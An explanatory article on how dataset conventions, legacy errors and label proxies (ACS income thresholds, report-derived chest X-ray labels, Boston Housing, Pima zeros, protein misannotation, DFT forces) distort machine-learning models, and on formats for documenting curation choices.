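The employment label is more surprising. The Census Bureau uses separate codes for civilians who were at work, civilians who had a job but were not at work, and members of the armed forces. ACSEmployment counts only the first group as employed. It therefore labels a teacher on sick leave and a soldier on active duty "not employed," although the Bureau's description of the teacher's code begins with "civilian employed." A model that classified these people as employed would be marked wrong on the held-out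 test.

Folktables users can easily change the income threshold because the underlying survey file records income in dollars. Adult users can do the same by switching to IPUMS Adult. The dollar figures still reflect some curation choices, since the Census Bureau caps very high incomes and fills in missing ones, but users can check whether a result depends on the threshold.

### When the rule or the world changes

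Ding and colleagues kept the $50,000 threshold in ACSIncome so that it could replace Adult directly. But because of inflation, $50,000 in 1994 was worth about $85,000 in 2018, so the meaning of the label shifted from "well paid" toward "somewhat above average." About 24 percent of people earned more than the threshold in 1994, compared with about 37 percent of the workers in the 2018 task.

Ding and colleagues trained the same kind of model on the 1994 and 2018 datasets and measured how many of the people earning above $50,000 it correctly identified. In 1994 it identified 58.0 percent of the white high earners and 46.5 percent of the Black ones, a gap of 11.5 points. In 2018 the figures were 66.5 and 51.7 percent, a gap of 14.8 points. Ding and colleagues take this as evidence that more data and social progress don't automatically reduce such gaps. That may well be true, but their experiment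 also showed that fairness gaps depend on the threshold, and $50,000 was worth much less in 2018 than in 1994. Comparing the two years at the same income percentile would show how much of the wider gap comes from the lower threshold.

The effect is smaller over shorter periods. A model trained on ACSIncome data from 2014 and tested on each year up to 2018 lost a little accuracy, while its demographic parity gap hardly changed. Ordinary pay rises would have moved some people over the fixed threshold in those years, so part of the lost accuracy may come from the label.

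Agencies sometimes change the rule that defines a label. In January 2010 the US National Weather Service raised its minimum size for severe hail from three-quarters of an inch to one inch, so 0.8-inch hail counted as severe in 2009 but not in 2011. If 40 percent of severe hail reports had been for stones between the two sizes, the number of severe reports would drop by 40 percent with no change in the weather. A model given the year as an input could then learn that storms had become milder. A developer who has the recorded sizes can apply one threshold to all years, but the later records will still be missing some smaller hail if observers stopped reporting it once it no longer counted as severe.

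A change in how an agency stores numbers can have a similar effect. The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph the Earth's land in several colors. Until January 2022, software could calculate the share of light a surface reflects by dividing each pixel value by 10,000. The agency then began adding 1,000 to the pixel values, because the format cannot store the negative numbers that very dark surfaces can produce. Users now have to subtract 1,000 before dividing.

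Consider a field that reflects 5 percent of red light and 40 percent of near-infrared light. A common index of plant growth divides the difference between the two by their sum:

$$\frac{0.40-0.05}{0.40+0.05} \approx 0.78.$$

Software that ignores the new offset reads the values as 15 and 50 percent, and the index falls to

$$\frac{0.50-0.15}{0.50+0.15} \approx 0.54.$$

If the index is the label, the model learns that vegetation thinned everywhere in one month. Users can fully reverse this change, unlike the hail change, because the agency added the same number to every pixel and documented it.

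### Labels from radiologists' reports

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) released a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 findings. The labels came from the radiologists' written reports rather than from a new reading of the images. *ChestX-ray8* (2017) describes how two programs searched the reports for the names of diseases and the team merged the results. Further rules handled negation, so that "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion" counted as three absences. The label is therefore a proxy, and a "yes" for pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) means that the software classified the radiologist's report as saying the patient had one.

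Errors can enter when the radiologist writes the report and when the software reads it. The software is quite good at reading reports. *NegBio* (2017) tested a later labeling program on 900 reports that two people had annotated, and the program's F1 score was 94.4 percent. F1 accounts for both missed findings and false alarms, and a perfect score is 100 percent.

The reports were a bigger problem in *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019), which compared reports with a radiologist's labels of the images for 1,000 studies. In 239 cases the report was normal but the image label was not, and in 194 cases it was the other way around. Some of these disagreements were mistakes, but others came from different customs. If a heart was borderline enlarged, the radiologist writing the report might mention it to be safe, while the one labeling images tended to ignore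 it.

In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), a radiologist reread a sample of the NIH images and found that the labels did not accurately reflect what the images showed. For most findings, the share of positive labels that were correct was 10 to 30 percent lower than the dataset's documentation indicated. Most images labeled "emphysema" showed air trapped under the skin, not the lung disease of the same name. A program that searches only for the word can't distinguish the two.

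Reports also leave out findings that radiologists consider unimportant. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined MURA, a public set of limb X-rays labeled "normal" or "abnormal." The labels marked 92 percent of fractures as abnormal but only 60 percent of cases of degenerative joint disease, so "abnormal" here means something closer to "worth mentioning." The researchers suspect that labels taken from clinical practice will often have this problem.

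### Learning the treatment in place of the disease

Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. If the patient has another X-ray while the drain is in, the report may still mention the pneumothorax, in which case the label is "yes." A model can lower its training loss by learning to recognize the tube.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues discovered this when a radiologist reviewed the errors of a model trained on the NIH collection. Many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without drains. The radiologist then labeled drains throughout the test set and found that 80 percent of the pneumothorax cases had one. The model's AUC, its chance of ranking a positive image above a negative one, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

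A simple calculation shows how little the overall score says about the disease. Suppose that 80 percent of the pneumothorax images and 2 percent of the others contain a drain. For a program that only answers yes or no, the AUC is the average of the share of positives it flags and the share of negatives it leaves alone. A program that flags every drain, and knows nothing about lungs, would score

$$\frac{0.80+0.98}{2} = 0.89.$$

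That is higher than the real model's 0.87, but the program would miss every untreated patient. Those patients most need to be found, because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

The problem affects CheXpert, a similar collection from Stanford Hospital, as well as the NIH data. Drains help explain why pneumothorax models trained on CheXpert worked better for one sex than the other. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found a significant difference in performance between men and women in ordinary test data, but no significant difference when equal shares of each had drains.

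### What newer X-ray datasets do

*CheXpert* (2019) also takes its labels from reports, but adds "uncertain" to "positive" and "negative." This preserves some of the radiologists' doubt, though developers still have to decide how to treat the uncertain labels. *German CheXpert Chest X-ray Radiology Report Labeler* (2023), for example, counted them as positive in one of its evaluations. CheXpert's documentation also makes clear that its pneumonia label is a proxy. Doctors diagnose pneumonia from more than an image, so the label means that the image suggests an infection.

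Labels made by people who look at the images can help considerably. The German team trained pneumothorax models on its own hospital data, and the AUC was 0.934 with labels from several human readers and 0.858 with labels taken from reports, even though the software had extracted pneumothorax from the reports with a sensitivity of 0.997. A model trained on the NIH collection scored 0.728 on the same test, but the test images also came from a hospital that was not in its training data.

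Google Research's *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* describes labels that panels of radiologists agreed on, but says that labeling hundreds of thousands of training images by hand is impractical. Developers can instead check a result against a smaller set of carefully made labels. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) used NIH images for its main experiment and then repeated it on SIIM-ACR, a dataset in which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax.

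An outline of a pneumothorax doesn't record whether the patient has a drain, and researchers are still adding that information. The NEATX dataset labels drains in part of the NIH collection. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), an AI coding agent used NEATX to build a drain detector with 97.1 percent accuracy, which the researchers then ran on the remaining images. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) did much the same for CheXpert with a weaker detector, which had an AUC of 0.84 on 60 test images, and discarded images with uncertain predictions. Most of the new drain labels are therefore predictions from another model. They are accurate enough to reveal a large effect, but discarding the uncertain images leaves out the drains that are hardest to see.

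### The same catalyst in four laboratories

Even a number from an instrument depends on how people took the reading. *For AI to drive science discoveries, highly reproducible data is key* (Zandonella, 2026) describes a study led by SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory. The researchers wanted data for models that predict how well a catalyst turns carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide, a first step toward making fuel. Teams at SLAC, Stanford, Penn State and the University of California, Santa Barbara tested the same rhodium-based catalyst using a protocol they agreed on in advance.

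The four laboratories still measured different amounts of carbon monoxide and of methane, an unwanted by-product. Zandonella gives no figures for the differences. The teams traced them to a handful of causes, and one of the largest was how hard people had shaken or stirred the mixture. The results became more consistent after the laboratories standardized their methods further. Robert Rioux, a co-author, said in Penn State's *Variations between labs can misinform scientific AI models, team reports* (2026) that this was the first study of its kind in heterogeneous catalysis, where the catalyst is usually a solid and the reacting chemicals are gases or liquids.

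A related paper, *The ever-evolving active site* (Barber, Chen and colleagues, 2026), shows how many details a protocol has to fix. Each test used between 1 and 20 milligrams of catalyst, shaken for 15 seconds with about 500 milligrams of silica. Methane production fell to a low level after 6 hours at 580°C, but took up to 16 hours to do so at 560°C. Heating the catalyst in nitrogen beforehand greatly improved the initial results of some samples but made little difference after 16 hours. A database with a single column for methane would need to specify the hour and the temperature, or the same catalyst could appear in it as both good and bad.

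Zandonella writes that a computer could not learn from four sets of data with different outcomes. It would learn something, though, namely an average of the laboratories, weighted by how often each one tested the catalyst. If laboratory $l$ reads too high by $b_l$ and the true value for catalyst $x$ is $g(x)$, the model approaches

$$g(x) + \sum_l P(l \mid x)\, b_l,$$

where $P(l \mid x)$ is the share of the catalyst's tests that came from laboratory $l$. If every laboratory tests every catalyst equally often, the sum is the same for all of them and the model still ranks them correctly.

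Published results are rarely so balanced, because laboratories tend to test their own catalysts. Suppose two catalysts for converting carbon dioxide both have a true score of 80. One laboratory reads 5 points too high and does nine-tenths of the tests on the first catalyst. The other reads 5 points too low and does nine-tenths of the tests on the second. The model learns a score of 84 for the first and 76 for the second. Adding the laboratory as an input can correct this, much as an allocation flag can for imputed earnings, but only if the laboratories have tested some of the same catalysts.

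Hursán, Pellumbi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in a neighboring field, the conversion of carbon dioxide with electricity, in *Toward Standardization in CO2 Electrolysis*. Another way to deal with differences between laboratories is to have one person take all the measurements. *Importance of consistent and well-dispersed catalyst datasets for machine learning* used data collected this way on consistent equipment, and a simple description of each catalyst's ingredients was enough for a model to learn which combinations worked. But if that researcher's equipment read 5 points too high, the model's predictions would also be too high, and nothing in the dataset would reveal the error.

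### When a convention does harm

Every dataset needs conventions, such as whether a person on leave counts as employed or how large a heart must be to count as enlarged. If the dataset's creators don't set them, each annotator will decide separately. The catalyst study shows how much trouble an incomplete rule can cause. An arbitrary rule can be more useful than a sensible one if people apply it more consistently.

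Convenient labels can also suit their creators' purpose. Ding and colleagues made their tasks for comparing algorithms, which they distinguish from studying inequality itself. Two algorithms tested on ACSEmployment use the same odd definition of a job, so comparing them can still be informative.

The harm begins when someone treats the label as the quantity it stands for. If a state used a model trained on ACSEmployment to decide whom to offer help finding work, some offers would go to soldiers and to parents on leave. A hospital that bought a pneumothorax detector for its emergency department would be relying on a score measured mostly on patients who already had a chest tube.

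## Old errors that survive in copies

Gilley and Pace corrected eight miscoded values in a widely used table of Boston house prices in 1996, according to the dataset notes on Ecosyste.ms. The R package mlbench still includes an uncorrected version, according to RDocumentation's *Corrected Boston Housing Data*. Unlike a convention such as a $50,000 threshold, a legacy error has no reason behind it, but it can remain in copies for decades after it is corrected.

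Software libraries and course materials have their own copies of popular datasets, and fixing the original doesn't correct those copies. People who build a new dataset from an old one copy its mistakes too. Researchers also have a reason to keep using the old file, because a new method has to beat published scores that came from the uncorrected version. Anyone who fixes the data has to rerun the earlier methods to get a fair comparison.

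Yrjänäinen, Jonasson and Magnusson (2025), in *Iterative Data Curation with Theoretical Guarantees*, propose releasing data the way programmers release software, with a new version number for each fix and automatic tests to check that old errors haven't come back. The fixes reach only users who download the new version.

### Random errors and systematic errors

Suppose annotators get each yes-or-no label wrong with probability $r$, whatever the record contains. If the true probability of "yes" is $p$, the share of records labeled "yes" is

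$$p(1-r) + (1-p)r = (1-2r)p + r.$$

With $r = 0.1$, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.82, and 0.1 becomes 0.18. The model's predictions move toward 0.5 but stay in the right order as long as $r$ is below 0.5. A developer who knows $r$ can correct each prediction by subtracting $r$ and dividing the result by $1-2r$.

The order of the groups can change if some have more errors than others. If $r = 0.3$ in one group, a true probability of 0.8 becomes 0.62, which ranks that group below an error-free group with a true probability of 0.7.

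Errors that follow a pattern are worse than random ones. For example, a mushroom dataset in which every species is either always poisonous or always edible might have two faulty copies. In the first, a random tenth of the labels are wrong. In the second, death caps make up a tenth of the records and are all labelled edible.

| | Random errors | Death caps entered as edible |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 10% | 10% |
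| Learned chance that a death cap is poisonous | 90% | 0% |
| Trained model's score on the file's labels | 90% | 100% |
| Trained model's score on the true labels | 100% | 90% |

The model trained on the first copy picks the more likely answer for each species and is always right, but it scores only 90 percent on the held-out test. The model trained on the second copy gets a perfect test score but classifies death caps as edible. The "emphysema" labels that software extracted from radiologists' reports contain systematic errors like those in the second copy.

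### Boston Housing

In *Hedonic Housing Prices and the Demand for Clean Air*, Harrison and Rubinfeld (1978) wanted to estimate how much people would pay for cleaner air. They compared house prices, pollution and other traits, such as crime and class sizes, across 506 census tracts around Boston. Machine-learning courses and papers later used the same data instead to predict a tract's median house price from the other 13 variables.

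In *Revisiting the Boston data set*, Bivand (2017) traces the data set's house prices to a 1970 census question that asked homeowners how much they thought their property would sell for. Owners picked a bracket, from under $5,000 to over $50,000, and the Census Bureau calculated median values from the number of answers in each bracket. A model trained on these data therefore learns to predict what owners believed their houses were worth.

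The median home value fell in the top bracket in 15 tracts, and the table lists all of them at $50,000. The University of Toronto's *The Boston Housing Dataset* (1996) notes that 16 tracts are at exactly $50,000, while only 15 are between $40,000 and $50,000. Harrison and Rubinfeld don't mention a cap. As with capped salaries, a model learns the cap as the price of homes in the most expensive neighborhoods.

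A less visible problem is that values in the pollution column repeat. They came from a simulation that divided the region into zones, 96 of which cover the tracts in the table, so each value appears in about five tracts on average. Tax rates and class sizes also repeat across all the tracts in a town. After a random split, a flexible model can use these repeats to identify a test tract's neighborhood and reproduce the prices it learned there, so the test partly measures memorization, as it does with donated earnings.

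When Bivand regrouped the prices into the 96 zones, the estimated effect of pollution on prices rose markedly. It more than tripled when he also included conditions in neighboring zones. Copying the values had distorted the estimate that Harrison and Rubinfeld had built the table to produce.

Another column, called B, is a formula based on the share of Black residents, $b$:

$$B = 1000(b - 0.63)^2.$$

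Harrison and Rubinfeld assumed that white buyers' prejudice would lower prices as the Black share of the population rose from zero, and that discrimination in the housing market would raise them again at very high shares. Fairlearn, a project that makes software for assessing fairness, notes in *Revisiting the Boston Housing Dataset* that they gave no evidence for this curve or for the turning point at 63 percent. Because the formula squares the difference between the share and 63 percent, shares of 53 and 73 percent both give a value of 10, and a model can't tell them apart from this column alone. Fairlearn warns that models will reproduce the racism in these patterns, and that dropping the column isn't enough because other columns are related to it.

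In 2017 the maintainers and users of scikit-learn, a popular Python library, debated whether to replace the Boston Housing dataset. Raschka (2017), in *Replacing the Boston Housing Prices dataset*, argued against removing it quickly because old tutorials and many projects' automated tests depended on it. Varoquaux (2017) agreed that breaking people's code is a real drawback. The library deprecated the dataset in version 1.0 and scheduled its removal for version 1.2. *sklearn.datasets.load boston* gives column B as a reason. Fairlearn kept a copy for teaching that shows a warning by default.

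### Zeros in the Pima diabetes data

The US National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases collected another dataset often used in teaching, a table of data on 768 women of Pima heritage in Arizona. The usual task is to predict which of them have diabetes. The table lists a blood pressure of zero for 35 of the women, a body mass index of zero for 11 and a blood glucose of zero for 5. These values are impossible in a living person, so the zeros evidently stand for missing measurements. Insulin is zero for 374 women, nearly half the table. The University of California, Irvine, whose online repository made the table popular, described it as having no missing values until a user objected in 2011.

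Among the women with an insulin measurement, average insulin is about 207 for those with diabetes and 130 for the rest. Counting the zeros as measurements lowers the averages to about 100 and 69, which cuts the difference by more than half. A simple model trained with the zeros counted as measurements will therefore make insulin look like a much weaker sign of diabetes than it is.

A decision tree can separate the zeros, which stand for missing insulin measurements, from the other values. It can then learn that 37 percent of the women with no measurement have diabetes, compared with 33 percent of the others. This works on held-out data from the same table. But in a clinic that fills in missing results with an average, the tree would treat those patients as if someone had measured their insulin.

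Marking the impossible zeros in the Pima data as missing takes one line of code, but the user has to know which columns to change, because zero is a valid number of pregnancies. The mlbench package contains both the original table and a version with the missing values marked, so two people who say they used the Pima data may have trained on different values.

### Wrong labels in test sets

Errors in a test set can mislead people choosing between models. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller searched for such errors in ten well-known image, text and audio datasets. They used trained models to flag examples whose labels looked wrong, then had five paid workers review each flagged example, or a sample of them in the largest datasets. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

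On average, at least 3.3 percent of the labels were wrong. The rate was 0.15 percent for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and about 6 percent for ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photos. In a slower re-audit of ImageNet, experts spent 67 seconds on each image instead of 5. They found problems with 16 percent of the images that the model had not flagged, which raised the estimate for the whole test set to nearly 20 percent. But in more than half of those additional cases, two labels were both correct.

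Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models. But the ranking nearly reversed on the images that had been mislabeled and had a clear correct label. NASNet, a large model, fell from first by the original labels to 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues found that most of the errors were systematic, and suggest that larger models are better at learning the patterns in them.

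Some of this reversal is built into the comparison, because a model's answer can match the wrong label or the correct one but not both. A high score on the original labels therefore limits the score on the corrected ones. The method also favored models similar to ResNet-50, which flagged the images and supplied the suggested corrections. The result is still a reason for caution with messier data, since Northcutt and colleagues estimate that ResNet-18 would beat ResNet-50 on corrected labels if the share of mislabeled images rose from about 3 percent to 9 percent.

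### How a wrong protein function spreads

Biologists can read a protein's sequence much faster than they can find out what the protein does. In June 2025, UniProt, the main public protein database, added 2,299,276 sequences to TrEMBL, which is annotated automatically, and 434 to Swiss-Prot, which experts curate by hand (*RXNRECer Enables Fine-grained Enzymatic Function Annotation through Active Learning*, 2026). For most of the TrEMBL sequences, software finds a similar protein with a recorded function and copies that function into the new entry.

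Similar proteins often have different functions. *Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes, Brown and colleagues, 2009) examined 37 families of enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions) whose functions were already known from laboratory work. Swiss-Prot had almost no errors for most families. In three databases that relied mainly on automatic annotation, average error rates ranged from 5 to 63 percent across six larger groups of related families. Those groups contain many similar enzymes, so the rates may not apply to proteins in general.

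One entry, for example, was named "mandelate racemase," although its sequence matched the fuconate dehydratase family and had the parts needed for that family's reaction. Eleven very similar sequences had the same wrong name, probably because of copying. Overall, in 85 percent of the errors, the entry named a particular reaction when the evidence supported only a broader group or pointed to a related family.

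Repeated copying makes this worse. Suppose 2 percent of the original entries are wrong, and each round of copying gives a wrong function to 10 percent of the proteins that are matched to a correct entry. If errors never get fixed, the share of wrong entries in the third round is

$$1 - 0.98 \times 0.9^3 \approx 0.29.$$

In the largest database they studied, Schnoes and colleagues found almost no errors among the relevant sequences from 1993, but about 40 percent of those from 2005 were labeled with the wrong function.

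Corrections spread much more slowly. When Schnoes and colleagues later rechecked 111 of the wrong entries, 96 percent still listed the same wrong function. The database is an archive, and its annotations belong to the people who submitted them. Entries often don't give the source of a copied function, so nobody can trace which other entries need the same fix. Swiss-Prot had errors too. It listed a soybean protein as the enzyme glyoxalase I after experiments had identified it as a different enzyme.

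Some errors come from misreading a code. Databases describe an enzyme's reaction with an *EC number*, whose four parts go from general to specific. Curators leave the last parts blank if they don't know them. *ENZYMAP* describes how 58 of 135 *E. coli* genes in KEGG, a database of metabolic pathways, were given wrong reactions because a gene with an incomplete number had been matched to many or all of the reactions that shared that number.

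Laboratory tests can reveal errors that sequence comparisons miss. *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* tested 122 proteins from one enzyme class and inferred that at least 78 percent of the class may be labeled with the wrong function.

### From database to model and back

Developers train models on these databases to predict the functions of other proteins. In *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* (2025), de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues checked one model's predictions for 453 *E. coli* proteins whose functions were supposedly unknown.

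| Result of the check | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Correct, but already in UniProt | 136 |
| Correct, but less precise than UniProt | 27 |
| Correct and new to UniProt | 3 |
| Uncertain | 42 |
| Inconsistent with the evidence | 245 |

The model classified 12 proteins as histidine kinases, though none of them resembled that family. It predicted that another protein makes mycothiol, a substance that *E. coli* doesn't produce. An earlier test-tube study had apparently confirmed the model's prediction for a protein called YciO, but YciO worked about 20,000 times more slowly than the enzyme known to do that job. Experiments in living cells showed that YciO can't replace that enzyme.

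Wrong training labels may not have caused these mistakes. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues point to uneven training data and a lack of biological context, and a model that defaults to common answers could predict too many histidine kinases even if its training database had no errors. But a wrong prediction becomes a legacy error once someone enters it as an annotation. UniProt already uses a language model, ProtNLM, to name proteins, so future models may learn from incorrect names that an earlier model generated.

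Models also learn how detailed annotations usually are. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) describes a model that often got the main function right but added partners or mechanisms missing from the curated entry. The paper attributes this to training on very detailed entries. General-purpose models can also be too specific. In *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026), Gemini 4 Neon put one protein in the right family but gave it the name and substrate of another member.

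Testing a model against a more current database can expose outdated labels in its training data. The model in *AlphaFunctor* (2026) learned old function terms from Swiss-Prot, and many of them counted as false positives when it was tested against a database that updates its terms more regularly.

Models can also help sort out conflicting entries. In *Knowledge before Reasoning*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked five general language models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for complete EC numbers. Working from the sequence and a few simple properties, the models were right at most 16 percent of the time. When they could consult the EC numbers of similar proteins, the best setup for each model reached 73 to 76 percent, about the same as a simple vote among those proteins. The language models did much better than the vote on 148 enzymes whose annotations had been corrected by experiments,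 where similar entries can be misleading, but did worse by about as much on enzymes with several functions.

### Faulty forces in chemical data

Chemists train models to predict the forces on atoms so they can simulate how molecules move. The labels usually come from density functional theory (DFT), a method for approximating the quantum mechanics of electrons. DFT calculations are slow, and some settings that speed them up make the forces less accurate.

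The forces on all the atoms in an isolated molecule must add up to zero, which provides a simple check for errors in a dataset. *How Accurate Are DFT Forces?* (Kuryla, Berger and colleagues, 2025) found that several popular datasets often fail this check. In the part of the ANI-1x dataset that was meant to be more accurate, the forces added up to close enough to zero in only 0.1 percent of the structures. Passing the check doesn't prove that the forces are right, since errors on different atoms can cancel out.

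The team therefore recalculated the forces for 1,000 randomly chosen structures from each of four datasets, using the same theory but stricter settings. The table gives the typical (root mean square) difference from the released values, in thousandths of an electronvolt per angstrom (meV/Å).

| Dataset | Difference in forces (meV/Å) |
|---|---|
| ANI-1x, more detailed part | 33.2 |
| Transition1x | 26.9, or 4.0 without a few outliers |
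| AIMNet2 | 4.8 |
| SPICE | 1.7 |

The best general-purpose models have errors of about 10 meV/Å, so faulty labels can hide an improvement. If a model's errors are unrelated to those in the labels, the squares of the two errors add. On labels with an error of 33.2 meV/Å, as in ANI-1x, a model with a true error of 10 would score $\sqrt{10^2 + 33.2^2} \approx 34.7$, and one with a true error of 5 would score 33.6. The second model is twice as accurate but looks only 3 percent better. If the label errors follow a pattern, a model could improve its score by learning them.

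Much of the problem came from a time-saving approximation in older versions of a program called ORCA. A newer version largely fixes it, but upgrading doesn't change forces already published. The developers of SPICE, by contrast, reran faulty calculations for version 2 of their data. *Nutmeg and SPICE* (2024) explains that a bug in another program had produced very large forces in a small fraction of the first version's calculations, and that the developers initially filtered these out.

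Bluntzer, Tilly and Brunken (2026), in *ChemReporter*, measured how a few bad structures affect model error. They took about 1.6 million structures from the SPICE 2 portion of a larger dataset and removed about 6,000 that had unbalanced forces, extreme forces or implausible chemical bonds. They trained two kinds of model with and without those structures. Removing them, less than 0.4 percent of the data, lowered the average force error from 17.9 to 17.2 meV/Å for one model and from 17.3 to 16.5 meV/Å for the other.

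Force errors fell for both models, though the gains are small and each figure averages only two training runs. Energy predictions mostly improved too, but one of the two error measures got worse for one model. Bluntzer and colleagues tested only on structures that had passed their filters, because a test set with the same faults could have hidden the benefit.

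## Recording curation choices so that users can see them

Few datasets have a built-in check like the one Kuryla and colleagues used on molecular forces. A salary copied from a donor record looks like any other salary, so users depend on the publisher's documentation to identify it.

### A record for an invented survey

If a statistics office surveyed workers about their pay and got 20,000 questionnaires back, a useful record of its curation choices could fit on one page.

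| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 1.2, released September 14, 2026 |
| Records left out | 1,000 of 20,000: 600 people under 16, 250 duplicates, 150 people who answered nothing about work |
| Annual earnings | Code 0: 14,060 as reported. Code 1: 190 reported above $150,000 and lowered to $150,000. Code 2: 4,180 from a donor in the same occupation. Code 3: 570 from a donor in any occupation |
| Donor matching | Sex, age band, education group and, for code 2, occupation |
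| Label "low paid" | Hourly pay under $15 through 2023, under $17 from January 2024 |
| Change log | 1.1: corrected 312 records that had monthly pay in the weekly column. 1.2: renamed the column "class" to "employer type" without changing any values |

The codes work as allocation flags in a column next to earnings. If a woman's row shows $38,500 and code 3, a user knows that the figure came from someone else, whose job may have been nothing like hers.

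A developer can use the table to predict some errors before training a model. Donors supplied 4,750 of the 19,000 earnings, or 25 percent, and union membership isn't on the matching list. A true union gap of 0.20 would therefore shrink to about 0.15, by the formula for match bias. For someone predicting pay by occupation, the main worry is the 570 records with code 3, which are easy to drop.

Counting exclusions by reason is sometimes not enough. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 stays, of which 1,000 ended in death, and it leaves 1,000 short stays out of the file. If 100 of those patients died, the death rate in the file remains at 10 percent. If 500 died, it falls to 5.6 percent. The count of excluded short stays is 1,000 in both cases, so the record should also give the number of deaths among them.

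Users can tell from the change log whether they need to act. Anyone who trained a model on version 1.0 should consider retraining it because of the 312 wrong values. Version 1.2 changed no values, but a program that reads a column called "class" will stop working.

### What the existing formats cover

The best-known standard way to describe a machine-learning dataset is the *datasheet*, a list of questions that Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. The dataset's creators explain in prose whether the file is a sample of something larger, what is missing from individual records, and how they cleaned and labeled the data. They also say whether they kept the raw data and who will correct errors. According to Bhardwaj and colleagues, datasheets describe a dataset's contents and some of its creators' design decisions. If the creators answer carefully, a datasheet could contain everything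 in the invented record except the codes for individual rows, but they can also answer every question so vaguely that it contains almost none of that information.

*Data cards*, from Google, record similar information in a more structured summary, with an overview for casual readers and more detail for specialists. The template has a place to list the columns with missing values and how the creators dealt with them. *Data statements*, which are for language data, include demographic details about the people who wrote the labels.

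Croissant, a format from the industry group MLCommons, describes a dataset's files and columns in a standard form that both people and software can read, so a program can load the data without custom code. It can also include a version number and a *checksum*, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone edits the file. An extension adds fields for missing data, imputation and labeling methods. These fields mostly contain free text, so a program can find the paragraph on imputation but can't use it to pick out the imputed rows. The data file needs a separate column to flag those rows, which Croissant can describe like any other.

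STANDING Together is a set of recommendations for health data, published in 2024. It focuses on which groups of patients a dataset contains, which are missing and why, so it is more useful for recording exclusions than for recording imputed values. It also recommends that people who use a dataset check whether its gaps matter for their purpose.

Researchers who use machine learning in science can follow reporting checklists such as REFORMS to describe which samples they left out, how much data was missing and how they defined the outcome. But they can describe only what they know, and a researcher who downloads a survey file without imputation flags doesn't know which earnings were filled in from other respondents' answers.

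### How complete the records are in practice

Bhardwaj and colleagues evaluated 25 datasets from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Some of the problems they found were in the scoring itself. Archivists and machine-learning researchers use some of the same words for different things, the criteria left a lot of room for interpretation, and it was hard to say how much a dataset's creators should be responsible for documenting.

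That question comes up with almost any dataset built from public data. For example, a datasheet for Adult that covered only its creators' own work would leave out the Census Bureau's hot-deck imputation.

*Beyond IID* (2026) collected 1,128 datasets from earlier benchmarks, public repositories and government websites to test models that make predictions from tables, and kept 142. Most of the others were duplicates, didn't represent a real use, or hadn't been published for a prediction task. People checked every result, which the paper calls "extremely labor-intensive," and attempts to give part of the job to AI agents had limited success. Many of the duplicates would have been easier to spot if each dataset had named its source file and version.

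The team also had to decide how to split each dataset for testing, and the right split depends on how the model will be used. A bank looking for fraud among past transactions can test on a random sample of them, but one that wants to stop fraud as it happens needs to test on transactions later than those in the training data, so the dataset needs a column of dates. Other datasets contain related records that have to stay together. In Boston Housing, for example, tracts in the same pollution zone should all be in the training set or all in the test set, which requires a column of zones.

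*Beyond IID* comes with a framework that stores this information in machine-readable form, along with notes on anomalies. Each dataset also has a notebook with the exact code used to process it. Code is more reliable than a prose description because anyone can run it and compare the results. But the notebook starts from the downloaded file, so it doesn't cover what an agency did to the data before releasing that file.

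Documentation can also be missing even when someone did the work. The Internal Revenue Service had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Bracken's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration later looked for records of data testing. One of five cases had documents describing the testing procedures, and the other four had no records of testing.

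Managers told the inspector general that staff had checked the data but had not prioritized documenting or standardizing the checks. Five cases are too few to estimate how common this is across the agency. The staff may well have checked the data, but someone who takes over one of those models can't see what they tested. The agency agreed with the recommendation to standardize and document the process, and says it has already done so.

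### Unlogged changes in federal health data

A record of curation choices also has to be updated when the dataset changes. In 2025, the law professor Janet Freilich and the medical professor Aaron Kesselheim compared descriptions of 232 US federal health datasets with archived copies. According to The Journalist's Resource's *Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows* (2025), they used Microsoft Word's comparison tool to look for changes between January 20 and March 25 of that year.

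*US government has altered scientific datasets since 20 January* (Collins, 2025) reports that researchers found substantial alterations in 114 of the US government datasets they examined. In 106 of them, agencies had replaced "gender" with "sex", according to *Trump officials ‘secretly’ changed US health data in ‘gender ideology’ crackdown* (Galvin, 2025). Only 15 of the altered datasets included a note about the change. The agencies gave no reason, but the researchers suspect the agencies were complying with an executive order President Trump issued on his first day in office.

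Some of the edits affected only descriptive text, but 89 datasets had changes to categories or classifications, such as column headings. One Department of Veterans Affairs dataset, on veterans' use of health care in 2021, stayed the same from its publication in 2022 until March 2025, when someone changed "gender" to "sex" in its title, its description and a column heading.

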